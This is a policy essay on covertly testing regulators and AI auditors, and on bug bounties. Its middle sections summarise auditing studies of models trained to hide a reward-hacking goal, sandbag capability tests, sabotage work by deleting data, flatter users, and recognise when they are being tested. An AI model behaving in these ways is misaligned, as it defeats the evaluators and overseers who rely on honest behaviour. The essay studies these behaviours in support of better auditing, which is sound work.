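The tester then varies how obvious the fault is, using absurd products to test whether anyone looks at the applications and plausible ones to test whether anyone checks the figures. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes fake products that ranged from a petrol-powered alarm clock to believable appliances whose invented figures beat anything on the market. *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that one "room air cleaner" was an electric heater with a feather duster and strips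 of fly paper attached. Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and never answered about three. Real companies tried to buy two of the certified products.

The three unanswered applications show why testers need to decide in advance how to score results. The programme caught 10% of the false products if only a rejection counts as a catch, and 25% if any result short of certification counts. An unanswered application might mean that someone had become suspicious, or that nobody had opened it.

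A covert test also needs some sound applications, for the same reason that a test of an incident desk needs harmless events. Similarly, a hotline test needs some calls about subjects other than AI. If operators misroute a quarter of all calls, poor handling of AI calls has a different cause and remedy than if they handle other calls well.

Investigators record the date of every contact, what the official asked and what the investigator answered. They can then trace a failure to a particular step and respond if the agency disputes the result. As a second test, they can compare their record with the institution's own files. Timko and Schmidt report that the city's system had not recorded most of the Comptroller's test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so a search of its files would have missed both those calls and the fault.

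An institution's records, if they are good, can also correct a test's results. In a state audit of New York's domestic violence hotline, reported by Newsday, 5 of 25 test calls (20%) failed to connect. The hotline's own logs for a 60-day period showed 170 failures among 2,814 calls (6%). The test calls revealed a serious fault, but their failure rate was about three times the rate in the logs, perhaps because the auditors happened to call at bad times. Testers can therefore make a few covert calls to find a fault and then use the logs to measure how often it occurs.

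After a test, the investigators tell the agency what they did and record its reply. Energy Star's managers agreed that the programme relied on manufacturers' own statements, but said that tests of products already on sale and reports from competitors kept standards up. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) states that the investigators had not tested those later controls. The test therefore proved that a fake product could get the label, but didn't show how many labelled products in shops were inefficient. Earlier inspections had found that the controls didn't ensure that products met the guidelines, which gave some reason to doubt the managers' defence.

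The agencies responded quickly. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program* credits GAO's briefing with prompting promises of more testing, and mentions subpoenas to three companies whose lamps fell short of federal standards. The Environmental Protection Agency soon ended automatic approval and began asking for laboratory reports. From 2011, manufacturers needed an independent body to certify their products, based on tests in a recognised laboratory, and some products already on sale had to undergo further tests each year. Inspectors had criticised the programme before without getting that result, probably because a table of percentages was easier to explain away than a heater with a feather duster on it.

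### Whether a second test finds repair

GAO has used the same method on bodies that guard against much worse harm, including the ethics boards that must approve medical experiments on people. For a 2009 report, investigators invented a company and a surgical gel, and sent three private boards a proposal to test the gel on patients. Two boards rejected it as too risky. The third approved it without discovering that the company and its lead researcher were fictitious. That board closed later that year, after the test became public.

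Sending the same proposal to several boards is more informative than sending it to one. Two boards saw the danger, so the third could hardly claim that it was impossible to spot. The result also exposed a weakness in the whole system, since a researcher could choose which board to approach, much as bond issuers choose among rating agencies.

The investigators also registered an ethics board of their own with the federal health department. Officials there told GAO that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true. A registry run this way records who claims to be a reviewer without confirming that the reviewer exists. Investigators could easily test California's planned registry of AI auditors the same way, by applying on behalf of an invented firm.

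The tests of licences for radioactive materials are more instructive, because GAO repeated them. In 2007 an invented company obtained a genuine licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days, without a visit from the commission. Investigators altered a copy to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them devices containing radioactive material. The investigators withdrew a second application, to the state of Maryland, because the state planned to visit the company's premises.

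The commission then began to require visits to unfamiliar applicants, which made the fraud harder. When GAO tried again, in a test reported in 2016, it had to rent premises to make its three companies look real, and regulators still refused two of them. The third got a licence, which the investigators used to arrange purchases from two sellers. Together, the purchases would have reached a more dangerous quantity.

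For a test published in 2022, the investigators forged licences instead of applying for one. Two sellers accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped radioactive material, which the investigators refused on delivery. Sellers of quantities that size did not have to check with the regulator that a licence was genuine. Altered paper licences had also worked in 2007, so the regulator had strengthened how it issued licences but for 15 years had left a known weakness in how they were checked at sale.

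A repeat test therefore needs two parts. The tester first runs the old test again to see whether the institution fixed the fault it was told about, then looks for the easiest remaining route, as a real adversary would.

### Frontier frameworks and transparency reports

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice apply the same idea to the most capable AI models, but the public may see less under the Code. The AI Office gets the full safety framework and a report on each model, while the public may get only summaries.

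Most studies so far have measured how complete such documents are. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the set of companies and the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored 52%.

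Products built on the models come with even less information. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

These studies mostly describe the period before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a tester could use them as a baseline and apply the same criteria to documents published since to see whether the law has made a difference. But completeness scores have the same limits as any scoring on paper, because a company can fill in every heading and still write something untrue. Some of the criteria may also matter little for safety, and IBM's score doesn't measure how dangerous its models are.

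To check whether a disclosure is true, the tester has to compare it with a record that the developer either does not control or made for another purpose.

| Claim | Record to compare it with | Mismatch to look for |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator tested the model before release | The evaluator's own dates and account of its access | The tests covered an earlier version, or began too late to affect the release |
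| The company followed its framework | The framework in force on the release date | A required test for which the report gives no result |
| The framework has not materially changed | Copies that an outsider archived each week | New wording with no published explanation |
| Redactions protect trade secrets or security | The unredacted copy that the developer has to keep | Passages that are merely embarrassing |

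Outsiders can make the first three comparisons now. The third deals with the overwriting that caused Gerchick and colleagues to lose part of their evidence. The last comparison requires an official with legal powers or the company's consent. Testers can also look for impossible figures, such as the impact ratios above 1. A comparable error would be an evaluation dated before the company finished training the model.

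When a company publishes no framework, the reason may be as hard to determine as it was in New York City. The company may be breaking SB 53 or may be exempt, and developers usually know better than anyone else whether a model's training exceeded the law's computing threshold. Testers can more easily tell which companies the European Code covers, because the Commission publishes a list of signatories. For California, a tester could ask the state to require a short declaration from any developer that outside estimates place near the threshold.

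It is harder to test whether any official reads the filings closely enough to notice a problem. A tester could plant a contradiction in the filing of a company that has agreed to take part. For example, a large developer could give one date for an evaluation in the body of its confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services and a different date in the appendix. In a later summary, it could describe results for a model version that it said elsewhere it had retired. The tester would then wait, perhaps for 30 days, to see whether anyone asks about the discrepancy.

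California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer needs written clearance from the Attorney General before putting a deliberate contradiction in a filing. The contradiction should concern a detail that no one would rely on in an emergency, and the tester should deposit a sealed correct version with a senior official before the developer submits the filing. Because the detail is trivial, an analyst may notice the contradiction and reasonably ignore it, so the tester should ask to see the analysts' notes at the end. The office needs clearer instructions if analysts noticed the problem and let it pass, and probably needs more staff if they never opened the file.

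The number of trials will be small, because few developers are large enough to file these summaries. If the office missed five out of five planted contradictions, it could still be noticing up to 45% of the contradictions in its files. That result would be bad enough to act on, because the office would be missing at least half of them. Noticing all five would prove much less, because the office could still be missing up to 45%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule.

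## Testing evaluators and auditors

Testers can plant a contradiction in a filing to check whether officials read it, or a fault in a model to check whether an evaluator would notice that the model is dangerous. But an evaluator who finds a fault might leave it out of the report to keep a client. A test of skill can't detect that, so testers need separate tests for competence and honesty.

### Planted flaws

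In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team searches for it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known one in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. If a reward model wrongly favoured recipes with chocolate, for instance, the language model added chocolate. It also learned not to reveal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send it messages and read the replies, did not.

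The fourth team may have failed because it lacked access, or it may just have been weaker. Unlike people, AI agents can replay the game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the same hidden goal in 13% of runs. When another program combined the findings of many parallel runs, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the goal, which suggests that access did matter. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse at finding other flaws.

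Neither experiment included a sound model, so an auditor who called every model dangerous would have appeared skilled. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Two of their five models were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The other three were sound, but two had odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

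Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the five models, and the only one they judged correctly was a sandbagger. They wrongly accused all three sound models of sandbagging, each with more than 90% confidence. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer made it perform far better, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The auditors also cleared one sound model, but became less sure about the sandbagger they had caught before. They finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

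Auditing worked much better in a game at Anthropic in January 2026. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two that were not saboteurs. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and judged all five models correctly. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Some transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but they were buried among thousands of others. These saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so they were easier to catch than the British sandbaggers.

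*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of planted flaws, with 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator with ordinary chat tools identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. But it could submit ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. A real audit report would be hard to use if nine of its ten accusations were false.

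| Experiment | Auditor | Flaws found | Sound models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Four human teams, one model | By 3 of 4 teams | No sound models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI agents, same model | In 13% of single runs, 42% of combined runs | No sound models |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training access | Human team, 160 hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training access | Same team, 80 more hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
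| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an automated auditor, 2 hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent, 56 models | In 35.5% to 58.0% of runs | No sound models |

The flaws differed too much in difficulty for the table to rank the auditors. Even within AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the audited model was trained. So a claim that an evaluator finds 60% of flaws means little unless the tester specifies which flaws.

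### How access and time change the result

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses lie detectors for language models to measure the value of access. Its score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added little. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts, so an evaluator negotiating with a developer should probably ask for some internal access before more computing power.

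AuditBench seems to contradict this, but it tested a different task. A lie detector looks for one known thing, whereas an auditor has to work out what might be wrong. AuditBench's tools for reading internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted the model, and on the hardest models they lowered the investigator's success by about four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or misread good evidence. In one case, the tool's output suggested that the model cheated on programming tests, but the agents kept asking the model general questions about puzzles.

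A tester can tell a lack of access from a lack of skill by giving the same evaluators more access in stages. The evaluators shouldn't learn their results between stages, and Taylor and colleagues' auditors didn't.

More time can help too. The British auditors ran out of time before training every model on every task. Later analysis suggested that finishing the work would probably have corrected two more verdicts, bringing the total to four correct out of five. The researchers had seen the answers by then, so this is weaker evidence than a blind result. Still, a government that allows two weeks for an evaluation should test its evaluators with the same limit.

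### Checking the planted flaws

An auditor can hardly be blamed for missing a planted flaw that does not appear. Before using 13 of the AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked that each showed its documented behaviour. The model had to show it in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed. A tester who skipped this check could have wrongly blamed the auditor for missing the behaviour in the other six.

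Auditors should be tested as carefully on sound models as on faulty ones, because they tend to find something wrong with sound models too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examining an unaltered model correctly concluded that it had no hidden behaviour only about half the time. Suppose one model in twenty has a serious hidden fault. An auditor who catches every fault but also accuses half of the sound models would be wrong in about nine out of ten accusations, and a developer or regulator would soon stop listening.

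The auditor must also have no easy way to discover the answer. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes precautions for a test in which the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only query medical models through a calculator program. The researchers added the flaws inside that program. They checked beforehand that the flawed and clean versions of a model answered every query in the same form, then logged all the auditor's calls and looked for attempts to inspect the program. Tests of human auditors need similar precautions, since a file name or a colleague's remark can reveal which model is flawed.

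### Proficiency tests in laboratories

Medical laboratories have taken tests of this kind for decades. In the United States, a laboratory that does regulated blood tests typically receives five samples of known content three times a year, and usually has to get at least 80% right each time. It must handle them like patients' samples and must not compare answers with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose permission to perform that test.

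AI regulators could copy the regular schedule and the separate permissions. An evaluator who is good at measuring a model's knowledge of biology may be poor at detecting sabotage, and a single general licence would hide that weakness.

However, laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests and may take extra care with them. Houston's forensic laboratory avoids this problem by mixing made-up evidence into its ordinary casework. A tester could do the same with an AI evaluator by putting a flawed model into the evaluator's normal queue, if a developer agreed to present the model as its own. This would be hard to arrange for the most advanced models, because evaluators would recognise a weaker substitute, but a developer could alter a copy of one of its most advanced models.

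### Whether auditors report what they find

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from audits of factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report.

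Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
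- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers secretly re-measured a sample of these plants too.

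Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so their reporting depended on the system and not just on which firms were honest.

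About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the highest readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

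The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this payment had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI auditors

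False reports were common in Gujarat despite formal rules against them. This is a warning for Illinois, where AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors. A state could instead assign AI auditors at random, pay them from a levy on developers and have someone repeat part of their work. Repeating the work would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second auditor to examine months later, while emissions change from day to day.

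Other parts of the scheme fit AI auditing less well. Engineers can measure smoke by a standard method, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Paying AI auditors to agree with a checker could teach them to guess the checker's opinion. Testing auditors with planted flaws avoids this because the tester knows the right answer.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them may hope for other work from the same developers, so random assignment would achieve less. New auditors would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning about a client is expensive.

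Finally, truthful reports changed the plants' behaviour in a state that punished plants for unfavourable reports. The regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. California's capped fines are much less of a threat to a large AI developer.

A tester can measure honesty before any such reform. The tester gives auditors a model with a flaw they are likely to find, and asks them to deposit their findings under seal before writing the usual report for the developer. If the report omits a flaw that is in the sealed findings, the auditors failed to be honest, or at least to report what they found. Auditors who know about the comparison will behave better than usual, so a regulator with legal powers should also compare old working notes with finished reports. A tester could also copy the Gujarat comparison by giving the same firm two similar jobs,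 one paid for by the developer and the other from a pool.

### Choosing which results to show

Skilled and honest evaluators can still leave the public with a false impression if the developer chooses which results to publish. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

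In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers confirmed the advantage by submitting several versions to the real site. The published score can be too high even when the versions are identical and every vote is fair, because scores vary by chance and the company keeps the highest.

A developer can also hire several safety evaluators and release only a favorable report. If each evaluator independently misses a certain fault 30% of the time, a developer that quietly hires three has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report. The remedy is to register every evaluation before it begins and publish every result, including those from evaluations the developer stopped early. A tester can ask evaluators for a list of all their contracts and compare it with the reports that developers have released.

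Models can also recognise some tests, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines this ability alongside sabotage.

### California and the European Union

SB 813 sets criteria for designating California's independent verification organisations, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from conducting a "covered AI audit" from that date.

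Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so a registered auditor might confirm that a company follows its procedures without examining a model. Only a planted flaw would test whether a firm can find a dangerous fault. California could require such a test before organisations that assess models are designated, and before auditors who assess models are registered. It has two years to prepare one before the registry opens.

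The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate regime in California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The association's objection has some force against a California-specific audit format but less against planted-flaw tests, since several governments could share the same set of flawed models.

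Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on an evaluator chosen by the developer. The Office can do this when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

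If the Office used that power only to let experts send messages to a model, they would be in the same position as the team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 game. Before sending experts to a real developer, the Office could test them on models with planted flaws, first through an interface and then with access to the weights. If they found many more flaws with the weights, the Office would have a good reason to demand weights from developers.

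### The secret American framework

Outsiders can't properly test the US system for checking AI models before release because the government has not published its terms. An executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration completed the voluntary framework for testing these models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

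Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director said it was withholding all 30 relevant records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

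For the framework itself, the government cited three exemptions in the Act, which cover classified national security information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within the government. There are sensible reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could benefit from knowing which dangers the government can't detect. Developers also want to protect trade secrets and launch plans, and to fix weaknesses before anyone publishes them.

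These reasons justify secrecy about the questions and some of the results, but they are much less convincing for the basic terms, such as who does the testing, how long it takes, what access the testers get and what follows a bad result. The European Central Bank publishes its rules for simulated attacks on banks, though the findings about each bank stay confidential. Without the American terms, an outsider cannot determine what the framework is supposed to catch, and so cannot set a detection rate for it. Congress could ask GAO, or an inspector general with the necessary clearance, to test the government's evaluators with planted flaws and publish only how many the evaluators found.

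### A worked design with ten models

Suppose a regulator wants to test two evaluation firms. A developer makes ten copies of one model, and a separate team plants a different flaw in each of four copies. For example, one copy hides its hacking ability and another weakens security code. Of the six sound copies, three get harmless odd habits and three get ordinary extra training, so that signs of retraining don't reveal which copies are flawed. Someone outside both firms confirms that the four flaws appear and that the six sound copies don't have them.

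Each firm has four weeks and the access it would get in a real evaluation. Neither knows how many copies are flawed. The firms agree not to confer, and the tester numbers the copies differently for each, which makes it harder to compare findings. For every copy, a firm deposits a sealed verdict with a description of any fault, then writes its usual report to the developer, which pays for the evaluation.

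The tester sets the scoring rules before the test, including whether a vague description of a fault counts as finding it. The AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* often noticed that a model favored animal welfare, but missed that it withheld information from users who might harm animals. A reasonable rule would give credit only if the developer could reproduce the fault from the description.

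| Pattern | Most likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms find all four flaws and accuse no sound copy | Both are competent at flaws of this difficulty | Try harder flaws |
| Each finds three, but they miss different ones | The firms complement each other | Use both on important models |
| Both miss the same flaw | They share a blind spot, or lacked the access they needed | Repeat with more access, then try a firm with different methods |
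| One finds four and the other finds one | They may differ in skill, but luck is possible | Repeat before dropping the weaker firm |
| Both accuse the same sound copy | Its odd habit misled them, or it has a fault that nobody planted | Examine the copy before counting a false alarm |
| A firm accuses nearly every copy | Its accusations carry little information | Require evidence that others can reproduce |
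| The sealed verdict names a fault that the report omits or plays down | The firm is competent but does not report honestly | Change who chooses and pays it |

Luck can explain some good scores. A firm that flagged four copies at random would get all four right only once in 210 tries, but at least three right 12% of the time. Luck could also explain why one firm found four flaws and another found only one. The two firms disagree on three flaws, and if they were equally skilled, one or the other would be right about all three a quarter of the time.

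The regulator must also decide how to combine the verdicts. Suppose each firm finds 70% of flaws and wrongly accuses 20% of sound models, and their errors are independent. If an accusation from either firm is enough to delay a release, the pair catches 91% of flaws but delays 36% of sound models. If both must agree, they delay only 4% of sound models but catch just 49% of flaws. Delaying a release for further study does much less harm than missing a dangerous model, so the either-firm rule makes sense for a first check. If the firms tend to miss the same flaws, a second opinion helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

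Four flaws are too few to certify a firm. A firm that found all four could still have a true detection rate as low as 47%, and one that flagged none of the six sound copies could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39%. If the regulator repeated the test each year with four new flaws, a firm that found all 20 over five years would have shown a detection rate of at least 86%, provided its staff and methods stayed much the same.

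## Testing bounties and whistleblower rewards

Bounties and whistleblower rules depend on people who happen to know of a problem and choose to report it, whereas evaluators and auditors are hired to look for faults. A test of a bounty or whistleblower scheme has to cover both whether people choose to report and what happens to their reports.

In a typical bounty, a sponsor publishes a list of the flaws it will pay for. An outsider finds one and sends a report, a reviewer tries to reproduce it, and the sponsor pays if the report is right. Bounties can fail because people create flaws so they can report them, because reviewers miss good reports among the worthless ones, or because those who know most stay silent.

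### Paying for tails

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to curb plague by offering the public one cent per rat, and they accepted a tail as proof, which saved them from disposing of the bodies, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. The historian Michael Vann, who reconstructed the episode from colonial archives, found that some people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Officials noticed tailless rats in the city, then discovered that people were raising rats for the bounty, and cancelled it. The records are incomplete, so nobody can tell what share of the tails came from farmed rats.

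Economists more often tell a similar story about British officials in Delhi, who supposedly paid for dead cobras until people began breeding the snakes. That story is poorly documented, so the Hanoi case is better to cite.

An AI company could make the same mistake by paying for each "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. One person could reword a single trick fifty times and claim fifty rewards. An employee could also introduce a flaw and have a friend report it.

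Before the bounty opens, a tester can ask a few people to spend a week trying to earn as much as they can without finding anything new. If they succeed, the sponsor could pay only once for each underlying cause and hold back part of the reward until a second test shows that the flaw is gone.

### Floods of reports

The team behind curl, a free data-transfer program used by billions of devices, ran a bug bounty from 2019 that paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then language models made it easy to write a plausible report without understanding the code, but someone still had to disprove each false one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025.

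The curl team tried milder remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

The months after the bounty ended provide weak evidence about the effect of stopping it. Stenberg wrote on the mailing list on 12 February 2026 that submissions were down, though some were still junk. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were real. Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement. When someone asked what curl had changed, an account called bagder, apparently Stenberg's, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By November,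 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had paid for in almost seven years, although it had offered money only in January that year.

Good reports can overwhelm people too. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said he was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, where anyone can help assess them.

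Other sponsors have also scaled back their bounties. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for others, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026. Most were wrong or of low quality. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

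Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows what can happen when finding flaws becomes much faster than fixing them. The project uses Anthropic's models to search important software for vulnerabilities, and the company lists many of them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the counts for 2 November 2026:

| Status | Number |
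|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet sent to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| – sent to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers have fixed about 4% of the valid flaws they received, based on the figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws as patched, including some whose maintainers never replied. That count would put the share at about 12%.

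Many of the reports were also new, because Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger in the previous two months. But 2,736 entries were already public in early September. The number marked fixed rose by only 15 in those two months, so either repairs or record-keeping had nearly stopped.

Checking is slow on Anthropic's side too. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic's reviewers had checked about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers ask for reports directly. curl joined and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five as real vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. Most of the reports were useful, but 40 of the 45 did not belong in an urgent security queue.

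A tester can measure how well a reporting channel handles a flood of weak reports. With the sponsor's permission, they send ten marked reports of serious flaws in a quiet month, and later send ten more among 500 weak ones. Many of the weak reports should be labeled "critical", because reporters exaggerate. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The tester then compares the two batches by how long the serious reports waited for a reader and how many the reviewers wrongly rejected.

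### The price of a wrong report

A reporter who cares only about money will send a report when

*p* × *R* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the report is right, *R* is the reward and *c* is the cost of preparing it. With a $500 reward and $100 of effort, only reports at least 20% likely to be right are worth sending. If a language model cuts the effort to $1, the bar falls to 0.2%. A reporter could then send 500 reports, get 499 of them wrong and still break even, while a reviewer who spent an hour on each would lose about three months of work.

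The sponsor could ask for a deposit, *D*, which the reporter loses if the report is wrong. The condition becomes

*p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *D* > *c*, or *p* > (*c* + *D*) ÷ (*R* + *D*).

With $1 of effort and a $20 deposit, the bar is 21 ÷ 520, or about 4%. Raising the bar back to 20% would take a deposit of about $124.

A deposit drives away people who have no money to spare or can't use the sponsor's payment system, such as a student in a poor country. It also discourages someone who sees a 3% chance of a catastrophic flaw, though the sponsor should want that report. It gives insiders a reason to stay away too, because a payment can reveal who they are.

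If the sponsor keeps the deposits, it also gains by rejecting correct reports. Reporters who expect it to reject half of all correct reports would need to be about 8% sure that theirs is correct before filing, twice the intended threshold. A neutral party should therefore hold the deposits, and reporters with a good record could be exempt from paying them.

Ending cash rewards may not stop a flood of reports, because *R* also includes credit for the discovery, which can help a researcher's career or a company's marketing. Anthropic, for example, received no payment for its 45 reports to curl.

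Fear of punishment can also cause a flood of reports. Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering, and can face fines if they miss one. The economist Előd Takáts used a model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) to show that very large fines push banks to report transactions they barely suspect, until investigators can no longer use the reports to decide where to look. Takáts found American data consistent with the model, and proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, which would work rather like a deposit.

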